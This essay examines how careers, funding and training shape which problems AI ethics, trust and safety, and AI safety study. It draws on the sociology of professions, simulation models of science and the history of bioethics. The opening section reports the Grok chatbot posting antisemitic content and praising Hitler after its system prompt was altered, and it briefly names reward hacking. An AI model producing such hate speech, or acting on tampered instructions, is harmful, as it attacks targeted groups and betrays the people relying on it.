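# How professionalisation shapes what AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety count as a problem

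## What does it mean for a safety field to become a profession?

People in AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety all try to prevent harm from computer systems. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, rights and social harm in AI systems. Trust and safety staff prevent and handle abuse and harmful content on online services. AI safety developed around concern about severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and people still dispute whether the name should cover more. Over roughly fifteen years, all three went from the concern of a few people to paid work. Sociologists call this professionalisation, the process by which an occupation gains careers, training, credentials, associations and standards. Professionalisation brings skilled people and steady money to a problem. It may also affect which problems they work on and which methods they accept as rigorous.

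On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic conspiracy theories, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People from all three fields commented on the incident.

Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025), computer scientists who study AI fairness and misuse, saw the problem in *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* as the power of the people who configure the model. A chatbot's operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every user's query. In May 2025 someone with access to Grok's system prompt used it to make the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in replies about baseball and Medicaid. Foulds and colleagues acknowledged that the July prompt contained no open request for hate speech, but they worried that the techniques developers use to align a model with human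 values also let a company's owners spread their own views. They wanted transparency, accountability and regulation.

To a trust and safety manager, the same posts are content that breaks a rule, and the job is to find them, take them down and prevent more. xAI responded publicly in these terms, saying it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A manager might also have complained about staffing, since Musk had earlier eliminated much of the platform's trust and safety team, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

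An alignment researcher studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would see a company that could not steer its own product. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which directs people towards AI safety work, interprets the incident this way in *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* It says that xAI fixed the fault within 16 hours, but only by going back to an earlier version, and that nobody should count on such an easy fix with a more powerful system. A few lines later, the same page lists the workers the organisation thinks the world needs, including technical researchers on control and alignment and evaluators who test systems before release.

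People do not always give the diagnosis associated with their own field. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI, described the episode as a problem of hate speech moderation, which is the trust and safety diagnosis. People also disagreed about the facts. In *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, the antisemitism researchers Beacken and Becker (2025) called Grok's behaviour "engineered, not emergent", while xAI blamed instructions that had led the chatbot to ignore its core values, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Still, all three diagnoses could be correct. Each calls for different research, and an organisation that can fund only one researcher has to choose between examining the record of who changed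 the prompt, studying the log of removed posts, and running an experiment on why a few lines of instruction altered a model's behaviour so widely.

### Occupation, profession, jurisdiction

A profession is an occupation that claims special knowledge and a recognised right to handle certain problems. In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) treated control as the essential feature, meaning that a profession's members decide whom to recruit, how to train them and how to judge their work. Craft workers had that control too, so Freidson added that professional work needs abstract knowledge, which people mostly learn in formal schooling. This schooling creates full-time teachers who need not practise for a living and can spend their time on research that extends the profession's ideas. Crafts have no such teachers and have to defend themselves against innovations from outsiders.

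The sociologist Andrew Abbott calls an occupation's accepted claim to a set of problems its jurisdiction, such as doctors' claim to illness. The book review *The system of professions* summarises his theory that professions compete for these claims. A credential is a degree, certificate, fellowship or registration that employers take as proof of competence. A licence, unlike a credential, is legally required to do the work.

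Problem choice, meaning which questions researchers or practitioners choose to work on, has received less attention than one might expect. In *The Other Merton Thesis*, Zuckerman pointed out that Robert Merton's classic study of seventeenth-century English science contained two arguments. The argument about Puritanism became famous, while the one about how interest shifts among the sciences, and how scientists choose problems within them, had much less influence.

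### Two accounts of why professions form

Most workers have nothing like the control that Freidson described, and sociologists have given two classic explanations of why some do.

The service account holds that professions have training schools, associations and codes of ethics to protect clients, because a modern society needs skills that clients cannot assess for themselves. A patient, for example, cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one until it is too late. Talcott Parsons's encyclopedia article *Professions* (1968) accordingly gives three criteria for a profession: formal training that some institution vouches for, skill in using that training, and some safeguard that members will use their competence responsibly.

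Magali Larson gave the rival explanation in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). Larson recalled in *Professions Today* (2018) that the research began with badly paid architects who could lose their jobs from one day to the next but still rejected a union as "unprofessional". Larson came to see professions as the result of a "professional project". *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) describes this as a systematic attempt to turn scarce knowledge and skill into secure social and financial rewards. Practitioners organise, agree on a course of training and make it the only way into the occupation. They also persuade the state and the public that untrained competitors offer a worse service. Members who complete the training are then sheltered from competition when they sell their services. Without that shelter, few recruits would accept the longer and harder training.

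Parsons treated assurances of responsible conduct as part of what makes an occupation a profession. Freidson saw them also as part of a sales effort, because an occupation has no power of its own and must persuade those who do, and they won't willingly grant a monopoly to people who look selfish. Harold Wilensky thought both sides exaggerated. His *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) traced the history of eighteen occupations, found a typical path that the established professions had followed, and concluded that very few others would reach the same authority. One obstacle is that lay people feel they already have an occupation's knowledge if it is too general, while knowledge that is too specific can be reduced to a routine. AI ethics looks exposed to the first problem and content moderation to the second. Wilensky recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980) that leaders of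 professional associations read the article and asked him to help them achieve professional status, which he declined to do.

Larson later found serious faults in the 1977 book. It covered only England and the United States, it ignored that the classic professions were mostly male and white, and it treated each profession as a unified actor from the start, when people had to build that unity. The last criticism applies with some force to AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety, which are loosely organised fields. Larson also wished the book had said more about professions as communities that share a way of talking. Trained practitioners work within what Larson, following Pierre Bourdieu, called "the unstated agreement about what questions to ask and not to ask".

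The service and market accounts can both be true of one field, and for most problems they lead to the same expectation, since clients often pay for what they need. They differ when a serious harm has no paying client, because only the service account gives some reason to expect professionals to study it anyway.

### Boundary work

Members of a field also have to say who and what lies outside it, an activity the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named "boundary-work". In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he looked at how scientists publicly draw the line between science and non-science and what they gain by it, setting aside the philosophers' question of what science really is.

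Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian London, at a time when British science offered few paid careers. Tyndall competed with the clergy and engineers for public authority. He presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, and encouraged a proposal, never carried out, to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. He presented science as pure, abstract theory when distinguishing it from the work of engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs owed little to universities. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical, but professional interest guided which side Tyndall emphasised.

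Gieryn expected professions to do boundary work when they want to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources for themselves by branding rivals as amateurs or impostors, or protect their autonomy by placing blame elsewhere.

Arguments between AI ethics and AI safety fit the pattern fairly well. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. Critics of AI safety say that talk of extinction draws talent and money away from people whom AI systems already hurt. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The first complaint is about resources and the second is about competence, and people can make either one sincerely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also observe that a discipline's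 boundaries shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert.

It is harder to say how solid the boundary between safety and ethics is. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. However, they sorted papers by keywords, a method that classed 51% of researchers with two or more papers as mixed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, reports considerable overlap in the two fields' concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Shared concerns with little collaboration are what one would expect if people, rather than the subject matter, created much of the division.

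### The three fields

AI ethics took shape in the 2010s around evidence of discrimination by systems already in use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace it to studies of face analysis, health care and search, and to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The conference accepted 70 main-track papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025. Many people in the field work at universities; others work in companies' "responsible AI" teams, research institutes, advocacy groups and government. They say they protect people and groups from discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. When a system fails, they tend to look for the cause in the institutions and histories around it.

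Of the three fields, trust and safety has existed longest as a job. Online services needed moderators as soon as they had large numbers of users, and some of those early staff have since moved into AI. Dave Willner, for example, was on Facebook's original moderation team and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the host's introduction to the talk *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*. The field's main association, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), grew out of a 2018 conference on content moderation. TSPA's *About Us* puts the global workforce at more than 100,000. Besides deleting posts, these workers handle fraud, police requests and legal compliance, and work on the software that applies the rules. Most work for online services or their contractors, and they say they protect users and the wider public from abuse.

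AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in the 2000s and early 2010s that a machine more capable than people could escape human control. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning that concern into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. People in the field now work at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities, and say they protect humanity from misuse, misaligned systems and loss of control. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics, as the number of safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,300. They openly criticise the field and supplied the definitions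 the model used, and a different definition of safety would give different figures. The increase is so large that it would probably still appear under quite different definitions.

Sociologists usually look for five marks of a profession: full-time jobs, training, an association, a code of ethics and a licence.

| Mark | AI ethics | Trust and safety | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
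| Training | University courses in many disciplines; no common syllabus | Mostly on the job; TSPA offers professional development | Fellowships, short courses and some doctorates; no common syllabus |
| Association | Scholarly conferences such as FAccT; shares IASEAI with AI safety | TSPA | Shares IASEAI with AI ethics |
| Code of ethics | Many published principles for AI systems; no binding code for practitioners | No binding code for the whole field | No binding code for the whole field |
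| Licence | None required | None required | None required |

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) serves both the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. General codes from computing societies cover practitioners who are members, but nobody can strike an AI ethicist or a content policy manager off a register. A field can also lose the marks of a profession after gaining them. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs across Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms.

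The empty bottom row matters for choosing between the two accounts, because without a licence there is no sheltered market in Larson's full sense. An employer can hire anyone it likes and call the job AI safety. Whoever pays for the work keeps most of the power over it that a licensed profession would hold. Freidson noticed that Chicago lawyers who served large corporations had more prestige than neighbourhood lawyers but less power over their clients, because clients who are few, well organised and rich "will call many of the shots". A safety researcher whose plausible employers are a handful of AI companies and a few large funders is in a position closer to the corporate lawyer's than to the family doctor's.

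### Which problems get left out, and why

Every field leaves out most problems, often for good reason. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, remarked in *You and Your Research* that in 30 years no colleague there had, to his knowledge, worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success would have been momentous, but nobody knew how to begin. So when few people study a grave harm, that doesn't prove that careers or money are the reason, because there may be no good way to attack the problem yet.

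Researchers also choose problems for reasons that have less to do with the problems themselves. In *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon warned that scientists seldom discuss this choice openly, and that without such discussion they may pick whatever leads to a paper in a valued journal, then a job, then tenure. A young researcher could do this without being cynical, just by copying successful teachers.

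The question is whether careers and money lead a field to work on different problems than it would if it chose them by importance and tractability. Importance is hard to measure because an AI ethicist and an alignment researcher may rank the same harms in opposite orders, and there is no neutral ranking to check theirs against. Two kinds of comparison avoid this difficulty. One sets a field's work against its own members' ranking of what matters. The other follows a single problem over time to see whether researchers leave it when the funding ends, even though the harm is as bad as before. In either case, the telling evidence would be a field that works almost entirely on one of two problems that are about equally serious and tractable, when only that one leads to a job, a grant or a product that someone will buy.

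## How can jobs and money change what honest researchers study?

Jobs and money can change what a field studies even if every researcher in it is honest. Sociologists, philosophers and modellers have proposed several ways this could happen. A simpler, competing explanation for what a field studies is that researchers work on problems that matter and that they can solve.

### Problems without a treatment

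Andrew Abbott's 1988 book, *The System of Professions*, divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, a practitioner gathers information about a client's trouble and matches it to a kind of problem the profession recognises. In treatment, the practitioner gives instructions for dealing with the problem. Inference is the reasoning used to choose a treatment when the diagnosis doesn't settle it. A doctor needs almost no inference to treat a simple ear infection, but a lot to treat a patient with several diseases whose drugs interfere with one another.

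Here is an invented example of how this could narrow a field. Patients complain that a hospital's triage software sends them home too early. A fairness specialist compares the software's errors across groups of patients, finds that the training data left out one group, and retrains the software. Suppose instead that the software is accurate and the hospital is using it to ration too few beds. The specialist can't fix a shortage of beds, but can either redescribe the complaint as a fault in the software or tell the patients to go elsewhere. Only the first option brings in work.

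Abbott was mainly concerned with competition between professions, so the claim that a profession loses sight of a problem when nobody will pay for a treatment is an extension of his theory. It seems more plausible for practitioners who depend on clients than for researchers. Neurologists studied Huntington's disease for more than a century, even though they couldn't slow it, because universities and public funders were willing to pay for understanding alone. The extension would be wrong if practitioners who depend on clients also spent years on problems they could neither treat nor make money from.

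### Funders who choose among honest researchers

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that money can also shape research by selection, and they use a medical disaster as their example. In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, and many thought drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, was cautious about it. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and a colleague named Winkle judged drugs by whether the irregular beats went away. Their studies took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

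Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were counting heartbeats.

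A large trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but over an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients who took them died, against 3.5% of those on the placebo, according to Wiki Journal Club's summary. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that drugs of this kind killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The companies do not seem to have corrupted the researchers. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1978, before working with industry, as in 1986, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner think that researchers already disagreed about methods, and that the companies paid those whose methods suited them.

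A sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced people unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation that rules this out. Twenty researchers choose between no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better, and updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
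2. Each researcher's methods make the two options look somewhat better or worse than they are. The methods differ from person to person, and a researcher keeps the same ones throughout.
3. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and copies the methods of someone already there, most often someone productive.

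The more money the company gave, the less likely the group was to settle on the better option, even though no individual changed their methods. When everyone used the same methods at the start, the company had nobody to pick out, so its money made no difference.

Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder to their model, as a reformer might suggest. When this funder supported the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because the company's money had already made its favoured researchers more productive, and they now received a second grant. The independent funder helped only when it ignored trials that the company had paid for. This is a problem for grant-makers that judge applicants by their track record, as most do.

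A simulation can only show that selection is possible. To show that it happened in a real field, we would need to know which methods each researcher favoured before the money arrived. If researchers changed their methods afterwards, persuasion or corruption would explain the result better. If the whole field already agreed on its methods, selection could not have caused the result.

Some evidence from the same period suggests that researchers could also go wrong for other reasons. In a first-person account at the James Lind Library, a researcher recalls a team that tested beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, but lost interest when they had little effect on arrhythmias and turned to a new arrhythmia drug instead. The researcher blames "fashion (based on inadequately tested theory)". Later trials found that beta blockers do reduce deaths after a heart attack, so the team had dropped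 a good question because of what cardiologists believed at the time.

### Methods that spread because they are quick

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that selection among research methods requires only that the methods vary, that some help careers more than others, and that students learn them from their teachers. If universities hire people who publish a lot, methods that produce many papers will spread, even if all the scientists are doing their best and no company with a product to sell is involved.

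Their model has 100 labs. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. Rigour takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a new study in any period is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Rigour also protects against false positives, meaning results that support a hypothesis which is in fact false. If *W* is the lab's power, the chance that it detects an effect that is really there, then its false positive rate is

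α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Labs can always publish positive results on new hypotheses, but never negative ones. At the end of each period, an old lab closes. The model then picks ten labs at random, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new lab, which inherits the founding lab's methods with small random changes.

At the start, every lab has a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. With these values, the formulas give a false positive rate of 5% and about 8 papers per 100 periods, 36% of them wrong. A lab with the same power but the minimum effort of 1 has a false positive rate of 67% and publishes about 68 papers in the same time, 88% of them wrong. Because the model rewards only the number of papers, the low-effort lab's students start most of the new labs. In the simulations, effort fell and false findings rose.

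Replication, the usual remedy, didn't stop effort from collapsing, even when Smaldino and McElreath made replications easy to publish and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the reward for publishing it. Forcing half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but didn't change where it ended. Careful labs could do better on average under these rules, but a few careless labs always escaped detection and had the best records of all, which matters more than the average if only the best records lead to jobs.

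For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power in 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over that period, although critics had complained about it since 1962. I would expect something like this if careers rewarded cheap studies, but it isn't strong evidence for the model. The cost of large samples could keep power low by itself, and the model predicts that power will decline, not just fail to improve.

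Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that scientists get credit for studying important topics, doing good work and earning their peers' respect, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards up. In a later model, *The natural selection of good science* (2020), labs can put effort into theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful methods then survive even without replication. Whether methods get worse therefore depends on what a field rewards and how well its members can pick hypotheses. A field that hired strictly by number of papers and still became more rigorous over several academic generations would be good evidence against the original model.

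Both models are about methods, but a similar argument applies to the choice of problems. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a hard problem may take years to yield anything publishable, so people who want to work on it may end up without jobs.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of selection is simple enough to do by hand. In this invented example, a field has two methods, one fast and one slow. In each round a new generation of labs replaces the old one, and every trainee keeps the method they learned. Labs that use the fast method place *r* times as many trainees in new labs as the others do. If the fast method starts with a share *p*₀ of the field, its share after *t* rounds is

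p(t) = p₀·rᵗ / (p₀·rᵗ + 1 − p₀)

Each round multiplies the ratio of fast labs to slow labs by *r*. Suppose the two methods start with equal shares.

| Round | Fast method's share, r = 3 | Fast method's share, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 96% | 63% |
| 5 | over 99% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99% | 86% |

Nobody in this field has changed their mind. If a fast lab places six trainees for every five from a slow lab (r = 1.2), people in the field might not notice the difference, yet the slow method falls from half the field to a seventh after ten rounds. A rare method can also take over. If the fast method starts at 1% of the field and r = 3, it reaches 71% after five rounds.

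The formula depends on trainees staying with what they learned. If many switch when they see better work elsewhere, the shares will not follow this curve. One could check this by comparing researchers' later papers with their supervisors'.

The formula also leaves out why fast labs place more trainees. They might be working less carefully, or their method might be better, in which case the same curve describes a field making progress. So when one method or problem takes over a field, that is not evidence that anything went wrong.

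### Shared training

Walter Powell used to see students in colourful clothes run into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out dressed for business, according to *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, an article from Stanford's business school. Powell and another young sociologist, Paul DiMaggio, wanted to know why people and organisations were so alike. Their 1983 paper, *The iron cage revisited*, argues that as a field takes shape, its organisations try to improve themselves and end up resembling one another.

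DiMaggio and Powell named three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. The coercive process is pressure from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a main funder. The mimetic process is imitation, which is tempting when nobody is sure what works. The normative process comes from the professions. People with the same training tend to see problems the same way, and they take that view to whichever organisation hires them.

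*The professions as an object of study* (2008), a discussion of Abbott's book, notes that associations in licensed professions oversee both education and practice through their power over licences. AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety have no licences, so any normative pressure has to come from courses, fellowships and hiring, which might make it weaker. But if a few programmes train most of the recruits, a company, a charity and a government institute could all have staff who learned the same list of problems from the same teachers. An outsider might then mistake their agreement for three independent judgements.

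Organisations also become alike when they face the same law or use the same technology, so it is easy to credit shared training by mistake. A test would compare organisations that recruit from the same programmes with similar ones that don't. If lists of problems varied as much within the first group as within the second, shared training would not be making them alike. A more basic objection, from Beckert (2010), is that the processes DiMaggio and Powell identified can also push organisations apart. For instance, a charity that sees every rival hiring the same kind of graduate may look for a different kind to stand out. If Beckert is right, anyone using the theory needs to state in advance whether they expect similarity or difference.

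### Undone science

Some research never happens because nobody with money wants it. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that is left unfunded, unfinished or ignored, even though social movements and other civil society groups think it would be widely useful. Governments and industry set most research agendas, and research is expensive, so it tends to follow the interests and assumptions of powerful groups. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because funders disagree and some research is cheap enough to do without them.

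One of the four cases concerns people living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. They suspected that the plants were making them ill, so they took their own air samples with cheap devices called buckets. A bucket collects air for a few minutes, so it could catch the peaks when a plant was burning off gas or had an accident. Regulators wanted a broad picture of air quality, so they sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's limits for these chemicals were averages over eight hours or a year. When activists announced in 2001 that benzene near one refinery had reached 29 times the legal limit, they were comparing a few minutes of air with a long-term average. A state official complained that the data couldn't be used that way.

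The official had a point about the statistics, but residents wanted to know whether short peaks were harming them, and a standard based on averages did not address that. The standards did help residents in one respect, because laboratories could analyse bucket samples with the same federal method that regulators used, which made the results harder to dismiss. In 2002, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in one Louisiana town after residents reported high readings. But the programme also measured long-term averages, so it left the question about peaks unanswered.

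Activists and public opinion can keep research from happening even when funding does not change. Another of the cases draws on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, some of whom avoided certain studies for fear of the public reaction. One refused to work with primates because of threats from animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but thought the idea was taboo because many Americans regard abstinence as the only treatment.

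A lack of funding would not explain why a particular question goes unstudied if competent researchers turned down money to study it. The explanation would also look weak if they took the money and learned nothing useful. Frickel and colleagues do not claim to know how common undone science is. They present their work as a first exploration of the idea, and three of their four cases come from health and the environment.

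### When a firm's procedures define the law

The legal scholar and sociologist Lauren Edelman described how the people subject to a rule can come to decide what it means. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with policies, training courses and complaint procedures. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book, describes an "army of experts", including consultants, personnel managers, lawyers, insurers and judges, who helped to develop and justify these measures.

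The courts then adopted the employers' view. According to another review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), judges began to mention an employer's procedures in their written opinions, then to treat the procedures as relevant to whether the employer had broken the law, and finally to defer to them. By the end, having the procedures counted as complying with the law. Someone who wanted to know whether a firm treated its workers fairly would instead learn whether it had an anti-discrimination policy.

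This is most likely to happen when the law is vague, nobody has a clear measure of results, and firms rely on specialists to tell them what the law requires. It can happen even if the specialists are sincere, because they are paid to produce something that a firm can adopt and a court can inspect, and a complaint procedure is much easier to inspect than fairness.

Edelman's account would be hard to defend if judges regularly examined figures on hiring, pay and promotion as well as firms' procedures, or if firms with elaborate procedures turned out to discriminate much less than firms without them. Two essays on the book allow for the second possibility. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that handing the law over to managers is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines when symbolic measures might work. A complaint procedure adopted for show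 could still help some of the people who use it.

### The rival explanation

Jobs and money may not be needed to explain what researchers study. Funders and hiring committees try to find questions that matter and that someone can answer. When they succeed, jobs and money collect around good questions, and an outsider sees the same pattern as if the money had come first. Many virologists built careers on HIV from the 1980s onwards mainly because a new virus was killing people.

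On this view, most of the discarded questions were poor ones. Frickel and colleagues themselves cite Harriet Zuckerman's observation that scientists' theories lead them to set aside some known gaps as not worth studying. Scientists are often right to do so, since a good theory helps them avoid wasting time. Other questions matter but can't be answered in practice. Frickel and colleagues describe a dispute over the many thousands of chlorinated chemicals. Critics of the industry argued that no government could ever test them all individually, so regulators should treat them as a single class. If the critics were right, more money for testing would not have closed the gap.

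The groups that list neglected problems also have interests. A movement that wants a chemical banned has a reason to call its dangers understudied, just as the manufacturer has a reason to call them well understood. Funders' choices can help a field as well as harm it. If the heart drugs had been better than no treatment, the same company money would have pushed cardiologists towards the truth.

I find this explanation convincing for a great many problems, but it has two weaknesses.

 

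How tractable a problem looks depends partly on earlier spending. Chemists had spent a century developing chlorine products, so by the 1990s the alternatives had few specialists and little funding. Research on them was technically feasible, but it would have looked like a poor career choice. The people who judge a question to be poor have also usually trained in the field that rejected it. In 1980, beta blockers looked like a dead end for heart failure to cardiologists, for reasons that seemed scientific but were wrong.

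The rival explanation doesn't easily fit the heart drugs, because nobody doubted that deaths mattered more than irregular beats, and a trial that counted deaths was possible, since researchers eventually ran one. Defenders of that explanation can still say that such a trial was too expensive to be a sensible early choice, and a speaker at Morganroth's conference called it "unreasonably expensive". But the companies would have had to pay for the trial, and they were already selling the drugs without it.

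## What happened when bioethics became a profession?

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, became paid work roughly forty years before AI ethics did, so we can see what happened to its early questions. The sociologist John Evans, who has written several books on the subject, argues that bioethicists largely stopped debating what medicine and technology are for once government officials became their main audience.

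### From conferences to a commission

During the 1960s, scientists held many meetings about technologies they had or hoped to have soon, such as birth control, organ transplants and human genetic engineering. They argued about ends, the goals people should use these technologies to pursue. *A Critical History of Bioethics* (Evans, 2022) gives the perfection of humanity, obedience to God and the elimination of inequality as examples. Theologians regarded such questions as their own territory and challenged the scientists' right to answer them. They used openly religious language at first, but by the early 1970s they had mostly switched to secular terms so that outsiders would listen, according to Evans's *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*. They were still asking what a human being is and what medicine is for.

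Research on patients became a scandal in the same years. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, published an article about experiments in which doctors had failed to tell patients the risks. Many people date modern healthcare ethics from this article, according to Scher and Kozlowska's *The Rise of Bioethics* (2018). In 1972 the public learned that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing poor black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them.

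Congress had been holding hearings since 1968 on whether to create a commission to oversee new medical technologies, and scientists feared politicians would start deciding which experiments to allow. In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. At most five of its eleven members could be scientists or doctors. Congress asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people and to write guidelines based on them.

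The commissioners answered the first request in the Belmont Report (1978), which sets out three principles and a practice for applying each. Researchers show respect for persons by getting informed consent. They show beneficence, which means doing good and avoiding harm, by weighing a study's risks against its benefits. They act justly by choosing subjects fairly, which means not experimenting on prisoners or orphans just because they are easy to reach. The commissioners presented these principles as "among those generally accepted in our cultural tradition", not as their own opinions.

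### Four principles and a career

In 1979 the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who had helped draft the Belmont Report, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics. They listed four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. This approach, known as principlism, spread from research to hospitals. Evans mentions a textbook for hospital ethicists that prints the principles on a card for consultants to carry in their pockets.

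The principles also appealed to people other than officials. They were easy to teach, and First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* suggests that their clear categories may have appealed to practitioners who needed terms for their problems. The number of places to teach them grew. The Hastings Center, an independent research institute, opened in 1969, and Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute soon followed. By 2003, virtually every major American university had a bioethics programme (Wolpe, *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*).

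Bioethics gained a large source of public money in 1990, when the Human Genome Project began and the US National Institutes of Health set aside 3% of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications. It later raised the share to 5%. Scholars could now make a career of studying whether employers and health insurers should be able to use people's genetic information against them, and Congress restricted both in 2008. But these scholars had less reason to ask whether anyone should sequence the genome, because their funding depended on the project.

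In 2018, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities began certifying hospital ethics consultants, who help staff, patients and families settle disagreements about care. Candidates need a degree and several hundred hours of experience, and must pass a multiple-choice examination. Multiple-choice questions need agreed answers, so they suit the routine of a consultation better than an argument about the purpose of medicine. Certification is voluntary. Abtroun and Williams-Jones point out in *Bioéthique et "bioéthicien"* that bioethics is not an officially recognised profession, even in North America.

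### Evans's argument

Evans made his case in *Playing God?* (2002), a study of the debate about human genetic engineering. He collected publications on the subject from the late 1950s to 1995 and used citation patterns to work out who was allied with whom. He also studied documents and interviews from two commissions, one set up by the government and the other by the United Methodist Church. According to Ritola's 2003 review, the book splits the debate into four periods with about the same number of publications in each.

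Evans sorted arguments into two kinds, which he called thick and thin. In a thick argument, people debate ends and means together, and ask whether a technology is consistent with their ultimate values. In a thin one, they take the ends for granted and ask whether the technology is the most effective way to reach them. "Should we try to improve the human species?" belongs to a thick debate about genetic engineering, while "Is this technique safe, and did the patient agree to it?" belongs to a thin one. Evans found that the debate had gone from thick to thin, and explained the change roughly as follows:

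1. In the mid-1960s, theologians challenged the goals that scientists had proposed. The public took notice, and legislators began to consider limits on research.
2. Scientists scaled back their claims and said that they only wanted to relieve suffering. They lobbied against regulation and helped to steer the debate towards government advisory commissions.
3. The commissions wrote for officials. An unelected official must not appear to impose personal values, so officials preferred ends that they could attribute to everybody. They also liked a short list, because weighing four principles against one another looks like a calculation that citizens can check.
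4. People who argued in this way became the new profession of bioethics. People who wanted to debate ends found that nobody on the committees would join in, and many of them left.

Anyone who stayed in bioethics had to restate their concerns in terms of its principles. In the early 1980s, a government commission decided that religious worries about "playing God" were really about safety. Bioethicists who opposed heritable genetic changes could find only one argument besides safety that fitted the principles, which was that people who don't exist yet cannot consent to an experiment. Evans considers this argument a poor substitute for the idea that each generation has duties to the next.

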